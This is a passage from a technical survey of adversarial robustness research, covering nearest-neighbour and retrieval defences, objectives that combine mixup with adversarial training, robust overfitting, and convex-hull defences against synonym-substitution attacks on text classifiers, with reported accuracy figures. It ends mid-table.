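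On handwritten digits, Deep kNN had 98.83% clean accuracy. An earlier adaptive attack by Papernot and McDaniel moved the image's first-layer features towards those of a single example. It reduced accuracy to 88.91% when each pixel could change by up to 0.2 of the brightness range. The smoothed attack reduced accuracy to 17.44% under the same limit, and to zero at a limit of 0.3. Rejecting answers with credibility below 0.1 would still have let through 28% of the adversarial examples at the 0.2 limit, and would have reduced clean accuracy to 91.15%.

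*AdvKnn* (2019) reached a similar conclusion about the need for gradients and approximates the neighbour search with a differentiable block. *ASK* (2021) uses a soft version of the kNN vote both to attack and to train a defence.

In *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (2019), Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues searched databases of up to 50 billion images for an input's 50 nearest neighbours and averaged a network's predictions for them, ignoring its prediction for the input itself. They named Zhao and Cho's network as one of the two methods most similar to theirs. When the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence, accuracy under PGD was 46.2% with a database of a billion images chosen to match ImageNet's classes, and 28.6% with only the ImageNet training set.

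Dubey and colleagues then designed attacks on the defence itself. These broke it when the attacker knew everything, but it remained effective when the attacker had only a much smaller image database. The defence can therefore have practical value, but only if its own database stays secret.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, improved their attack by updating the chosen examples and the distance η as the attack changed the image. They measured the average Euclidean change needed to fool each classifier on handwritten digits, so a larger number means a more robust classifier.

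| Classifier | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|
| kNN on pixels | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| Deep kNN | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| Deep kNN, one layer | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| Dubey and colleagues' method | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Deep kNN, adversarially trained | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| Deep kNN, one layer, adversarially trained | 2.93 | 2.30 |
| Dubey and colleagues' method, adversarially trained | 2.70 | 2.40 |

For comparison, a standard gradient attack needed an average change of 1.40 to fool an ordinary network and 2.83 to fool an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained one-layer version seemed to beat adversarial training alone under the older attack, but no neighbour method did under the newer one. Sitawarin and Wagner cautioned that they had tested Dubey and colleagues' method only on digits, so it might do better on ImageNet.

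They did not attack Zhao and Cho's network, whose true robustness remains unknown, but their method should work on it with little change. An attacker could pull the image's retrieval features towards examples of a wrong class until those examples became its neighbours. The hull would then contain mostly wrong-class features, and even a classifier that behaved perfectly inside the hull would give the wrong answer. Local mixup cannot prevent this, because it trains g to follow the neighbours' labels.

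### Few neighbours or many

There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that five or ten neighbours are enough. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) studied kNN on two overlapping classes, where the same input can have either label. They proved that if k stays fixed as the training set grows, the distance to the nearest adversarial example shrinks to zero in the overlapping region. This is because, with enough data, some nearby point will have k nearest neighbours that all have the wrong label.

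They also proved that kNN becomes as robust as the most accurate possible classifier if k grows at least in proportion to √(dn log n), for n examples in d dimensions. If the constant of proportionality is 1, k is about 41,000 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. It is an open question whether so many neighbours are necessary.

In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) found that a classifier with the best possible error rate should smooth over a region wider than the attack. If the probability of each label changes at a limited rate, the width should be at least proportional to √r for an attack of size r. For an attack of size 0.01, the width would be about 0.1, up to a constant. The region covered by a fixed number of neighbours shrinks as the dataset grows and eventually becomes too narrow. Neither result applies directly to Zhao and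 Cho's network, which passes mixed features to a trained classifier instead of counting votes.

Suppose instead that the classes do not overlap, and that an image's nearest neighbour of the correct class is at distance a while its nearest neighbour of another class is at distance a + δ. Moving the image by less than δ/2 leaves the correct neighbour closer, so a classifier that copies the nearest label still labels the image correctly. Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, used this argument to prove that such a classifier resists every small enough attack on well-separated data. The result supports Zhao and Cho's suggestion that retrieving by raw pixels would make retrieval much harder to fool, though somewhat less accurate.

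On 45 two-class problems from CIFAR-10, the nearest-pixel classifier was much less accurate on clean images than TRADES, a form of adversarial training, averaging 75.11% against 92.71%. Averaged over two kinds of attack, it scored 55.84% and TRADES 50.60%. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score 50% on these problems, clean or attacked, so neither average under attack is impressive.

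The results on handwritten digits are harder to accept. Hagai and Weiss reported 85.42% accuracy when an attacker could move an image by a Euclidean distance of 8.4. Sitawarin and Wagner fooled kNN on handwritten digits with an average change of 2.19, so an attacker allowed a change nearly four times as large should succeed on most images.

### Retrieval defences since 2025

Braakman (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmentation for Adversarial Robust Visual Classification*, made the whole retrieval classifier differentiable, which answers the main objection to Zhao and Cho's tests. The classifier works on top of pretrained networks and needs only one or two stored examples per class. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 80.1% on clean images and 64.7% under PGD. Braakman found that the model became robust when it relied entirely on retrieved examples, as Zhao and Cho's does.

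This is the most promising result for retrieval, but a differentiable system can still mask its gradients. For example, if one stored example gets almost all the weight, small changes to the input barely affect the output until most of the weight shifts to another example. An adaptive attack on the features, like Sitawarin and Wagner's, would be a better test than PGD on the final loss.

*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares an image's features in successive layers with the typical features of each class. Without adversarial training, the method had 44.17% accuracy under attack, compared with 52.94% for an adversarially trained network. On clean images, the method was more accurate, at 82.77% against 77.64%.

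Other recent work uses adversarial training to make features more reliable. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested image search with CLIP, a network that represents images and text in a shared space. The attack changed each pixel by up to 4/255 to move an image's features as far as possible from their original position. An adversarially trained version of CLIP still retrieved a similar image in most of the examples shown, and was harder to fool than two other networks. *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (2025) uses neighbours in the opposite way to Zhao and Cho. During training, it finds the closest example from another class and removes the part of the image's features that points towards that example.

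## Training objectives that combine mixing with adversarial training

Mixup trains a network on long segments between examples, while adversarial training covers a small box of perturbations around each example. Several groups have combined them because each covers inputs the other leaves out. The resulting networks often appear at least two points more robust under PGD than with adversarial training alone, but the best of these objectives gain about one point under AutoAttack.

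The objectives differ mainly in whether training perturbs the images before or after mixing them, and in whether it picks a random point on the segment between two examples or searches for the point where the network does worst. Most experiments used CIFAR-10 and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255, so figures given without a dataset refer to that setting.

### Perturbing first, then mixing

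Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, wanted to recover the accuracy on clean images that adversarial training loses. Each training step has four parts:

1. Mix pairs of clean images and their labels, and compute the usual mixup loss.
2. Use PGD to perturb each clean image separately, within the limit.
3. Mix pairs of perturbed images, average their original labels in the same way, and compute the loss again.
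4. Update the network on the average of the two losses.

With x̂ᵢ as the perturbed version of xᵢ, and ỹ as the mixed label, the objective is

½ · L( f(λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ), ỹ ) + ½ · L( f(λx̂ᵢ + (1 − λ)x̂ⱼ), ỹ )

PGD searches for the two perturbations but does not search around the mixture itself, and the mixing weight λ is random. A second version mixes in a random layer, as Manifold Mixup does.

The table gives the accuracy of adversarial training, then of the mixup version of Interpolated Adversarial Training. Both methods trained on clean images as well as adversarial images made with seven-step PGD.

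| Dataset and network | Clean (%) | PGD, 7 steps (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 87.68 / 93.55 | 49.03 / 50.12 | 45.13 / 45.11 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.88 / 89.88 | 42.24 / 44.57 | 39.00 / 38.38 |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 93.86 / 96.53 | 53.03 / 54.26 | 46.53 / 41.60 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.73 / 96.37 | 53.00 / 52.31 | 45.60 / 45.38 |

Clean accuracy rose in every case, by almost six points on the larger CIFAR-10 network. The small advantage under seven steps disappeared under twenty, and on SVHN it turned into a loss of 4.9 points. (The Manifold Mixup version avoided that loss, with 47.21%.)

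The usual checks did not reveal masked gradients. Attacks transferred from other networks were weaker than direct ones, a large enough perturbation limit brought the error to 100%, and increasing the attack from 20 to 1,000 steps at a limit of 5/255 raised the error by only half a percentage point.

Lamb and colleagues' objective did worse than adversarial training under AutoAttack. In *Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured 36.43% accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained with the objective, against 47.25% for adversarial training. A WideResNet trained with the objective kept 50.85% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 11.51% under AutoAttack. This 39-point gap suggests that PGD was failing for some reason other than the network's robustness. In *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses*, Lau, Liu and colleagues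 (2021) found a much smaller difference between the objective and adversarial training on a ResNet-18, with 41.27% against 44.71% under AutoAttack.

Both groups were promoting rival methods, and the difference between their results shows how much the training setup matters. Mixing may not explain the whole drop, because Interpolated Adversarial Training gives clean images half the weight in its training loss, while Chen and Lau compared it with networks trained only on perturbed images.

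Lamb and colleagues also extended the bound that Zhang, Deng and colleagues proved for ordinary mixup. For two classes and a network that classifies all the perturbed training images correctly, the loss on the perturbed mixtures is approximately an upper bound on a harder adversarial loss, in which the attacker makes the usual perturbation and is then allowed a second one. The size of the second perturbation depends on the same cosine as before, between the gradient and the image, so it can be close to zero. The theorem is a reason to expect mixing to do little harm to the training objective, but it doesn't establish whether the final loss is low enough to stop attacks on new images.

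#### Mixing an image with its own perturbation

Adversarial Vertex Mixup needs no second example. Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, mix each image with a point beyond its own adversarial example. If PGD finds the perturbation δ, the far end of the segment, or adversarial vertex, is

x_av = x + γδ

where γ is at least 1. Training then draws a weight a evenly between 0 and 1 and uses

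x̂ = a·x + (1 − a)·x_av

ŷ = a·φ(y, λ₁) + (1 − a)·φ(y, λ₂)

The function φ(y, λ) gives the correct class a probability of λ and divides the rest equally among the other classes.

With the CIFAR-10 settings of γ = 2, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1, the clean image keeps its full label, and the vertex's label gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1. The PGD example lies halfway between them, so its label gives the correct class 0.55 and each other class 0.05. Half of the training points therefore lie beyond the perturbation that PGD found. This applies the linear-label rule in a direction that ordinary mixup does not cover, but only in the single direction that PGD found.

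| Training method | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD, 10 steps (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) | CW, 20 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.88 | 62.68 | 47.69 | 46.34 | 47.35 |
| Adversarial training, softened labels | 87.28 | 66.09 | 53.49 | 50.87 | 50.60 |
| Adversarial Vertex Mixup | 93.24 | 78.25 | 62.67 | 58.23 | 53.63 |

The CW attack in the last column takes PGD steps but uses Carlini and Wagner's loss instead of cross-entropy. Against it, Adversarial Vertex Mixup's gain over adversarial training shrinks from 11.9 points to 6.3, and softening the labels without mixing gives 3.3 of those 6.3 points. Adversarial Vertex Mixup also lost 4.4 points when the number of PGD steps was doubled, compared with 1.4 for adversarial training, so a longer attack might well have reduced the gain further.

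Lee and colleagues suggested that linear interpolation makes a network generalise narrowly to the features it saw in training, and warned that the network may not withstand other kinds of attack. To get more varied perturbations, they combined their method with Feature Scatter, an attack that takes into account the relations between images in a batch. Accuracy rose to 82.31% under 20-step PGD and 71.88% under CW.

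These figures look too good. The best setting gave the correct class a probability of 0.5 at the clean image and 0.7 at the vertex, so the network learned to become more confident in the correct class as the image moved in the direction of the attack. Lowering the 0.7 to 0.3 reduced accuracy under PGD from 82.31% to 57.67%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was slightly higher under FGSM (78.92%) than on clean images (78.62%), so the attack was less effective than leaving the images unchanged. The training probably changed the slope of the loss so that it misleads the attack, which is a form of gradient masking.

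### Averaged perturbations shrink

Mixing images after perturbing them weakens the perturbations. Suppose PGD has moved every pixel of two images up or down by the maximum, ε, and the directions in one image are independent of those in the other. When we mix the images equally, the perturbations agree on half of the pixels, where their average is still +ε or −ε, and cancel to zero on the rest, so the mean size of the perturbation falls from ε to ε/2.

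For other weights, the pixels that agree keep a perturbation of size ε, and those that disagree keep |2λ − 1|ε. The mean size is then

ε · max(λ, 1 − λ)

At α = 1, the heavier image has an average weight of 0.75, so the network trains on perturbations that average three quarters of their full size.

Real perturbations are not independent. In a linear model with two classes, the worst perturbation for a cat image is the opposite of the worst one for a dog image. An equal mixture of a cat and a dog, which lies between the classes, therefore has no perturbation left, while a mixture of two cats keeps all of it.

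The mixed perturbation can also point in the wrong direction. PGD chose each perturbation to raise the loss on its own image, and Lau and colleagues point out that mixing two of these perturbations need not give the one that raises the loss most on the mixed image. If PGD runs after mixing, the perturbation has its full size and suits the image used for training.

Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification*, compared mixing images before perturbing them with perturbing them before mixing, using the same ResNet-18 and no loss on clean images. Mixing first gave 51.9% accuracy under 100-step PGD, and perturbing first gave 49.7%. Under AutoAttack the gap narrowed to half a point (47.1% against 46.6%), and both orders fell below the 47.3% of adversarial training without mixing. Mixing first also reduced clean accuracy to 78.5%, four points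 below the other order. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) reports the same trade-off, finding that mixing clean images makes a network more robust but less accurate than mixing images that are already adversarial.

Bunk and colleagues' version of perturbing images before mixing them had slightly lower clean accuracy than adversarial training, 82.5% against 83.3%. The large gain in clean accuracy that Lamb and colleagues reported therefore probably comes from mixing the clean images, not the perturbed ones.

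### Mixing first, then perturbing

The basic form of this objective applies adversarial training to a mixture as if it were an ordinary example:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L( f(λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ + δ), ỹ ) ]

Lau and colleagues call this step Robust Mixup. It is one part of a larger method, Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training, which also perturbs a compressed description of the image. They use a normalizing flow, a generative network G that can run in both directions. Running it backwards turns an image into a list of numbers, called a latent vector, and running it forwards recovers the image exactly. Training mixes two images into x̃ and then searches for a latent perturbation ζ and a pixel perturbation δ together:

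max over ζ, δ of L( f( G(G⁻¹(x̃) + ζ) + δ ), ỹ )

The latent perturbation is supposed to move the image along the data manifold, and the pixel perturbation can move it off.

| Training method, ResNet-18 | Clean (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.15 | 49.85 | 44.71 |
| With latent perturbations, no mixing | 82.75 | 53.15 | 47.47 |
| With latent perturbations, perturbing then mixing | 83.08 | 53.12 | 47.59 |
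| With latent perturbations, mixing then perturbing | 83.16 | 53.68 | 47.58 |

The latent perturbations produced nearly all of the improvement. Changing the order of mixing and perturbing added 0.56 points under PGD and nothing under AutoAttack. But this was a weak test of the order, because Lau and colleagues set the mixing parameter to 0.1. If λ came from the usual symmetric distribution, the heavier image had about 94% of the weight on average, so perturbing first would have shrunk a typical perturbation by only about 6%.

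#### Choosing pairs the network still gets wrong

Guided Interpolation also perturbs after mixing, but it chooses which images to mix. Chen and colleagues call a training image attackable if PGD can make the current network misclassify it. As training goes on, fewer images remain attackable, and they argue that the network then has less to learn from. Their remedy works as follows:

1. During each pass through the data, record which original images are attackable.
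2. In the next pass, draw random pairs from that set and mix each pair equally, with λ fixed at 0.5.
3. Run PGD on the mixtures and on a batch of original images.
4. Train on equal numbers of both.

About 90% of the mixtures made this way were attackable, meaning PGD could push the network's answer away from both original classes.

Chen and colleagues fixed λ because they believe that linear behaviour between classes damages robustness. Adversarial training teaches the network to keep its output constant around each image, whereas mixup teaches it to start changing its output as soon as the input moves towards another class. In their view these objectives conflict, and mixing only at the midpoint avoids the conflict because the network can stay constant near each image and change abruptly in between.

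The conflict is real for close pairs but mild for typical ones. By Yousefzadeh's measurements, two CIFAR-10 training images are on average about eleven times as far apart as the usual attack can move an image. If the output changed steadily from "cat" to "dog" over that average distance, an attacker moving straight towards the dog would lower the probability of "cat" from 1 to about 0.91, which would not change the answer. For the closest pair in the training set, the same move would cover 63% of the distance between them and reverse the answer if their labels differed. The argument therefore counts more against local mixing than against mixing random pairs.

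The experimental support is also mixed. Fixing λ at 0.5 gave better accuracy under 20-step PGD than drawing it at random. But the same group's training curves show that adversarial training was more robust with ordinary mixup than without it, even though mixup made the network's output change linearly between classes.

### Searching along the segment

All the methods so far leave the position along the segment to chance or fix it in advance. Bunk and colleagues search for it. Their Adversarially Optimized Mixup looks for the mixture on which the network's prediction differs most from the mixed label:

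min over θ of E[ max over δᵢ, δⱼ, λ of D( f(λ(xᵢ + δᵢ) + (1 − λ)(xⱼ + δⱼ)), ỹ ) ]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Each PGD step adjusts both perturbations and the weight λ, keeping λ between 0.65 and 1 so that one image always dominates. This is the most direct attempt to enforce the linear-label rule, because training concentrates on inputs where the network's output departs from it. Defences for text use a similar search over mixtures of word vectors.

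Moving both endpoints lets the search cover more of the space than perturbing the mixture does, as Bunk and colleagues argued, but only if λ can move as well. For a fixed λ, the two searches cover the same box around the mixture. The endpoint perturbations add up to λδᵢ + (1 − λ)δⱼ, which cannot exceed ε on any pixel, and setting δᵢ = δⱼ = δ produces every perturbation δ that mixing first would allow.

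Even so, the version with a fixed λ scored 48.2% under AutoAttack, compared with 47.1% for mixing first. That difference must come from something else, such as the starting point of the search, the range of mixing weights or chance. Letting the search change λ as well raised the score to 48.7%. On CIFAR-100, changing λ made almost no difference. Accuracy under 100-step PGD was 29.1%, compared with 29.2% when λ was fixed. Both were well above the 24.9% for adversarial training alone, although Bunk and colleagues reported no AutoAttack results for that dataset.

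They also worried that the mixed label might be wrong if a perturbation pushed an image towards or away from its partner. Their correction sets the label weight according to how far along the segment between the two *perturbed* images the mixture lies. As published, the correction changes nothing, because that position is exactly λ. The runs with and without it were in effect repeats of the same experiment, and they scored 52.69% and 52.64% under AutoAttack.

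### Gains under PGD and under AutoAttack

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with adversarial training alone in the same group's tests. The PGD attacks took 20 steps, except those on Bunk and colleagues' WideResNet, which took ten.

| Objective | Tested by | Network | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolated Adversarial Training | Chen and colleagues | ResNet-18 | +8.9 | −9.9 | −10.8 |
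| Interpolated Adversarial Training | Chen and colleagues | WideResNet | +9.1 | −2.8 | −39.5 |
| Interpolated Adversarial Training | Lau and colleagues | ResNet-18 | +2.3 | −2.0 | −3.4 |
| Adversarially Optimized Mixup | Bunk and colleagues | ResNet-18 | −3.5 | +3.9 | +1.4 |
| Adversarially Optimized Mixup | Bunk and colleagues | WideResNet | −1.1 | +1.8 | +0.7 |
| Guided Interpolation | Chen and colleagues | ResNet-18 | −0.1 | +2.5 | +0.7 |
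| Guided Interpolation | Chen and colleagues | WideResNet | −0.2 | +2.3 | +1.0 |
| Guided Interpolation with TRADES | Chen and colleagues | WideResNet | −1.3 | +2.1 | +0.8 |

In every row, the result is worse under AutoAttack than under PGD, and the gains shrink by more than half. When Chen and colleagues added Guided Interpolation to a fast form of adversarial training that uses single-step attacks, accuracy rose from 46.14% to 48.42% under PGD but fell from 43.70% to 41.91% under AutoAttack.

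Soft labels may explain much of this pattern. A network trained on them is less confident, which changes the cross-entropy loss that ordinary PGD uses. AutoAttack also includes an attack that compares the scores of different classes, which low confidence should hinder less. Guided Interpolation's results on a ResNet-18 are consistent with this, with a gain of 2.5 points under PGD but only 0.2 under CW.

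The remaining gains of around one percentage point are plausible but small. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 50%, each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about half a point, although comparing two networks on the same images is more precise. The objectives that search for perturbations after mixing outperform adversarial training, while those that average separate perturbations do not, as one would expect from the arithmetic.

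### Mixup as a cure for robust overfitting

Mixing might be expected to fix robust overfitting, a weakness of adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) introduced the term in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, after finding that robust accuracy on new images peaks partway through training and then falls, while accuracy on the attacked training images keeps rising. In their main CIFAR-10 run, robust accuracy fell from 56.8% to 48.6%. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

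The simplest cure is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that did best on held-out images under attack. With 1,000 held-out images, Rice and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 53.1% under ten-step PGD. At its best setting of α = 1.4, mixup ended training at 50.9%. Weaker mixing did not prevent the overfitting, and stronger mixing held the network back too much. (Bunk and colleagues describe this version as mixing first and then attacking, so shrunken perturbations are not the reason.)

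Adding mixup to early stopping hardly helped. The best version of the network reached 53.7% with mixup and 53.3% without it, and both versions were chosen using the test set. Rice and colleagues found only one addition that clearly beat early stopping, 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier. With those, the best version reached 59.8%.

#### Weight averaging, mixup and CutMix

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found a way to get more out of mixing. They kept a running average of the network's weights and used that average for testing:

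θ′ ← 0.999 · θ′ + 0.001 · θ

Averaging works best when the networks being averaged are about equally good but make different mistakes. Robust overfitting makes the later networks worse, so averaging helps less. Mixup slows this overfitting, so averaging should help more when training uses mixup.

Without weight averaging, the best mixup network was clearly less robust than one trained with ordinary random crops, but with weight averaging it was more robust. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports the same reversal. Rebuffi and colleagues then measured the gain on a WideResNet, using AutoAttack together with another strong attack. With weight averaging, random crops gave 54.44% robust accuracy, to which mixup added 0.91 points and CutMix 3.06.

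Training with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, did not lead to robust overfitting even without averaging. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three versions of one network from different points in the same CutMix run. On the 10,000 test images, each version made an average of 888 mistakes that neither of the others made, even though their overall accuracy was about the same. Averaging could therefore correct many of these mistakes.

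The two methods also worked best at opposite strengths. Robust accuracy fell steadily as mixup became stronger, and was highest at α = 0.2, where most mixtures are close to real images. CutMix worked best with patches about 20 pixels wide, which cover 39% of a CIFAR-10 image. Rebuffi and colleagues suggested that blending destroys fine detail that a robust network needs, while pasting preserves it within each patch. As some support for this, they found that other changes to fine detail or colour, such as inverting an image, also reduced robustness.

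CutMix's success does not support the interpolation assumption in its usual form. CutMix averages labels but takes each pixel from only one image, so the mixed image does not lie on the segment between the two originals. The gain from CutMix was 1.8 points on a ResNet-18, where clean accuracy fell by 2.6 points, and only half a point on SVHN, where a pasted patch can easily bring in another digit.

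### Robust accuracy since 2021

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues' largest network trained with CutMix, a form of mixing in the broad sense, reached 60.07% on CIFAR-10. This was a RobustBench record for models trained without extra data.

By 2024, the best results were much higher, but the progress didn't come from mixing examples. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached about 74% at the same limit by adversarially training large networks on many synthetic images. They also studied how robustness depends on network size, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images, and predicted that it would level off near 90%. Newer models may have passed 74%.

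Small networks allow a closer comparison with the mixing objectives. Liu and Ojha (2025), in *RegMix*, add penalties that keep a network's predictions similar on a clean image, a randomly perturbed copy and an adversarial one. Despite the name, the method does not mix examples. They report a score of 48.93% under AutoAttack for their baseline, a ResNet-18 with ordinary PGD-based adversarial training. The same kind of network scored 44.71% in Lau and colleagues' tests, 47.25% in Chen and colleagues' and 47.3% in Bunk and colleagues'. This four-point spread is larger than any gain from mixing in the table above. Liu and Ojha's baseline is also slightly ahead of the best ResNet-18 result for Adversarially Optimized Mixup, 48.7%.

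## Convex hulls of word substitutes in language models

Mixtures of nearby images leave out most of the changes an attacker can make to a picture, but with text, a defender can choose a convex hull that contains every change in a particular attack. Suppose an attacker may replace any word in a film review with a synonym to make a classifier mistake a positive review for a negative one. The list of synonyms is finite, and the classifier first turns each word into a vector, typically a few hundred numbers. The defender can form the convex hull of the vectors for a word and its synonyms, then train the classifier to give the right answer everywhere inside it.

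This defence averages the vector of a single word with the vectors of its synonyms, separately at each position in the text, whereas mixup mixes whole training examples. It leaves the label unchanged, so it depends on the constant-label claim and does not use the linear-label rule.

### Real words at the corners

Suppose the synonyms "film", "movie" and "picture" have the two-dimensional vectors (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2). Their hull is a triangle whose corners are words an attacker can type. A mixture with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 lies at (1, 0.5), where there is no word to type. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that methods of this kind mix word vectors or a network's hidden states because averaging the words themselves would be meaningless.

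A classifier that is right at every point of the triangle is also right at the corners, so swapping one of the three words for another cannot cause an error. For a whole review, it must be right for every combination of points, one from each word's hull. Checking every combination of real words separately is impossible, because the average review in the IMDB dataset has about 6¹⁰⁸ combinations of synonyms, or roughly 10⁸⁴.

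The hull is the smallest convex region that contains all the synonyms, so simpler shapes such as boxes and balls fit them less well. The smallest upright box around the triangle has twice its area and includes the point (4, 2), which might belong to an unrelated word. A ball around "film" that reaches "movie" extends just as far in every other direction.

For a linear classifier, including the interior of the hull doesn't change the worst case, because the score of a mixture is the same mixture of the words' scores, so the lowest score is always at a corner. A deep network may have its lowest score somewhere in the interior, and training then protects it against inputs that no attacker can supply.

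### Searching for the worst mixture

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, proposed a defence called Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), which searches the hull for the mixture that does the most damage. If word i has T allowed choices with vectors vᵢ₁, …, vᵢT, the mixture is

v̂ᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = exp(ŵᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(ŵᵢₖ)

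Any real numbers ŵ give valid weights, so the search can follow the gradient freely without PGD's projection step.

To keep the search near real words, Dong and colleagues penalised the entropy of the weights:

H(wᵢ) = −Σⱼ wᵢⱼ log wᵢⱼ

Entropy is zero at a corner and largest at an even mixture. For three synonyms, an even mixture has an entropy of 1.10, while weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39. The full objective for a text x of L words with label y is

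min over θ, φ of E[ max over ŵ of −log p(y | v(x)) − (α/L) Σᵢ H(wᵢ) + β · KL( p(· | v(x)) ‖ p(· | v̂(x)) ) ]

Here φ stands for the word vectors and θ for the rest of the network. The first term is the ordinary loss on the original text. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions for the original text and for the mixture, so training brings the two closer. The entropy term affects only the search. Dong and colleagues set α to 10 and β to 4.

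They tested the method with two attacks, Genetic and PWWS, that look for harmful combinations of synonyms. The table gives the accuracy of an LSTM, an older type of language network, on IMDB reviews.

| Where training looks for bad inputs | Unaltered text (%) | Genetic (%) | PWWS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (ordinary training) | 88.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| A ball around each word | 84.6 | 20.1 | 11.7 |
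| A box around the synonyms | 76.8 | 64.7 | 59.6 |
| Real synonyms, chosen with the gradient | 83.2 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| The convex hull (ASCC) | 82.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 |

Training on the convex hull worked best, but training on well-chosen real synonyms gave most of the improvement. With BERT, a larger pretrained network, ASCC raised accuracy under the Genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2% but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.2% to 77.5%.

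Much of the protection comes from the word vectors. When Dong and colleagues froze the vectors from ASCC and trained a new LSTM on them normally, its accuracy under the Genetic attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% with standard vectors. ASCC training probably moved synonyms closer together, which would shrink the hull and limit how much a swap can change the input. Merging all linked synonyms into one group is the extreme version of this. Swaps then have no effect, but accuracy is only 71.3% with or without an attack, because chains of synonyms also join words with different meanings.

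### Sampling mixtures at random

Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) starts from random mixtures. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Defense against Synonym Substitution-based Adversarial Attacks via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, drew the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends mixup's Beta distribution to more than two items:

x̃ᵢ = Σⱼ βⱼ vᵢⱼ, with (β₁, …, β_m) ~ Dir(α₁, …, α_m)

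Training then minimises the average loss on the mixtures, with the original label:

min over θ, φ of E[ −log p(y | x̃) ]

An earlier version, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020), explains that the mixture becomes a single real word as every α approaches zero, and the plain average of all the words as every α grows without limit.

DNE takes three gradient steps towards a higher loss from each random mixture and trains on all the points along the way. It also widens the hull to include synonyms of synonyms, giving them half the α of direct synonyms. It needs the wider hull because it also mixes at test time. If an attacker has replaced "film" with "movie", DNE samples from the hull around "movie", which may reach beyond the hull around "film". The final answer is a weighted average of the predictions for 16 such samples.

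On IMDB, DNE raised an LSTM's accuracy under the Genetic attack from 0.2% to 82.8%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell only from 89.6% to 87.5%. Replacing words with random synonyms during training and testing, without any mixing, gave 35.5% under the same attack. Removing parts of DNE from a convolutional network shows how little random mixtures achieve alone:

| Version | Accuracy under Genetic (%) |
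|---|---|
| Full method | 75.4 |
| One prediction in place of the average | 66.0 |
| No gradient search | 40.8 |
| No synonyms of synonyms | 30.4 |
| Neither of these two | 17.0 |

Zhou and colleagues also started the search from random real words, which gave 54.6%, compared with 78.2% from evenly sampled mixtures. Real words may have done worse because, with weights of this exponential form, the gradient is exactly zero at a corner, so a search that starts there can't move. The gap therefore may not show that the interior is valuable. Dong and colleagues' result suggests that mixtures near real words are the most useful, provided the search can still reach them.

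### Gaps in the cover

Neither method proves that the classifier is right throughout the hull. ASCC searches for ten steps and DNE for three, but the space has several weights for every word of a long review, so both can miss the worst point. Training with boxes can provide a proof, because one can bound the network's output over a whole box, but the bounds are loose and accuracy on ordinary text falls.

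Training on points inside the hull also uses some of the network's capacity. Including the entropy term in ASCC training raised a convolutional network's accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7%, and its accuracy on unaltered text from 80.6% to 82.2%. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the term added only 1.4 points under PWWS. Some corners also waste capacity because they represent synonyms that do not fit the sentence. When Zhou and colleagues used a language model to filter out such synonyms, it removed 65% of the candidates on average.

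The most serious gap is the synonym list. Both methods built their lists from the eight nearest neighbours of each word's vector, after adjusting the vectors so that neighbours would be synonyms, and the attackers in the main experiments used the same lists. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, a group that includes three of Zhou's co-authors, gave the attacker a different list. They tested BERT on a news dataset with an attack called TextFooler:

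| Defence | Same list as the attacker (%) | Different list (%) |
|---|---|---|
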